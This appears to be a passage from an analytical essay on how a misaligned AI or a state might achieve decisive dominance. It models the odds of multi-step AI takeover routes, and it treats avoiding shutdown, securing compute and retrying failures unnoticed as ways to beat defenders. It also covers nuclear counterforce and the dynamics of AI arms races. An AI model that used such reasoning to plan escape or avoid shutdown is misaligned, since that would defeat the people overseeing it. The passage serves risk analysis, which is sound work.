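A critic who shows that one scenario is unlikely has therefore not shown that takeover is unlikely. But someone who lists many scenarios cannot simply combine their probabilities in this way, because the routes probably share steps. For example, nearly all of them require the AI to secure computing power and avoid being shut down early. If two of the five steps are common to all three routes, the chance of success falls to about 57%. Adding more routes that share those two steps could never raise it above 64%, the chance of completing both.

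The routes may also have hidden connections. If the AI has misunderstood how people will react, the same mistake could ruin both a plan to recruit allies and a plan to manipulate a government. Good cybersecurity could block several routes together. Dependence between steps can also help the AI, because an AI clever enough to complete the hardest step may well find the others easy, which would make the chance of completing all five much higher than 33%.

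A failed attempt could alert defenders. Suppose the AI tries its three routes one after another, and the first failure leads people to take precautions that cut each later step's chance of success from 80% to 50%. Each later attempt has only a 3% chance of working, and the chance that any of the three succeeds is about 37%, barely higher than with a single attempt. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *AGI Ruin* about people who might use a powerful AI to destroy the world's AI chips before someone else builds a dangerous system. He writes that they would not get a thousand failed tries "because people will notice".

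However, some failures attract little attention. An AI that fails to earn money in one way, for example, can try another without anyone learning of the failure. If it can try each of the first four steps twice, its chance of completing any one of them rises from 80% to 96%. With a single attempt at the fifth step, which might be an open attack, the whole plan then has a 68% chance of success. A slow campaign can therefore be more reliable than a quick plan with the same number of steps.

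A long campaign also gives people more time to notice it. Karnofsky expects that a few AIs would cause trouble before any general uprising, but that the world would keep using AI anyway. If he is right, defenders might learn much less than they should from an early failed attempt. Such a failure protects people only if they recognise it as an attempt and respond.

### Superweapons in the hands of a state

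Some writers make a similar claim about governments. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine, the view that the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise everyone else's defences with little effort. A state would start with an army, factories and territory, so it would avoid many of the problems an AI acting alone would have.

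*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents in many situations but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A cyberattack that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure, or a new generation of drones, might achieve this. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could also defeat nuclear forces, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by stopping every missile, and the rest of the world would be unable to resist it.

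Amadori and colleagues compare a state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, although Cortés needed a huge army of local allies. They also say superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so the advantage they expect could come from a series of inventions. On missile defence, they quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. That superweapon would depend on a huge industrial expansion, which rivals would have a chance to see.

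*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in capability must be extremely rapid, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and the leader must be able to defeat nuclear retaliation.

The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. If military capability doubles every six months, a country six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the country 64 times as capable. This is why many supporters of the dominance doctrine emphasize AI that automates AI research. But the calculation assumes that factories and armies can keep pace with the research and that the rival does not steal the results. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report doubts about both assumptions in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Sceptics note that even brilliant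 ideas have to go through procurement and production, and some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

An attacker must be almost perfect to defeat nuclear retaliation. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one before it fires. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 95%, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance against each launcher.

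The assumption that each submarine's survival is independent is doubtful here too. A sensor that made the ocean transparent could expose every submarine at once, which would make complete success more likely than this calculation implies, but a decoy that fooled the sensor could save the whole fleet. The attacker would risk losing its cities by relying on a technology it could never fully test against the real enemy. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His claim is uncertain, but the attacker would need to be sure that such countermeasures would fail.

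Rivals may also act before the weapon exists. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government might risk a limited war to stop an opponent's project if it expected that project to destroy its nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to restrain all sides, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. They recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so a government with a motive for preventive attack may still not carry one out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a balance based on sabotage is stable only if countries can see and reach each other's projects.

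Fear of superweapons could be dangerous even if the weapons never worked. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles but have no good way to measure an opponent's AI, so both sides might think they were ahead or about to fall fatally behind. Either belief could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

Barnett and Scher of MIRI list seven hard problems for an American national project. One is turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage, and they treat how to do this as a question for research. *AGI Ruin*, also from MIRI, presents the equivalent step as easy for a sufficiently capable AI. The two positions are compatible because a government has to protect its population throughout, which an AI that does not care about people would not need to do.

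Keeping control of the AI is another of the seven problems. Katzke and Futerman observe that only a very rapid leap could give a state a decisive advantage over other great powers, and that the risk of losing control is highest during such a leap. An AI able to defeat those powers would also threaten the government that built it.
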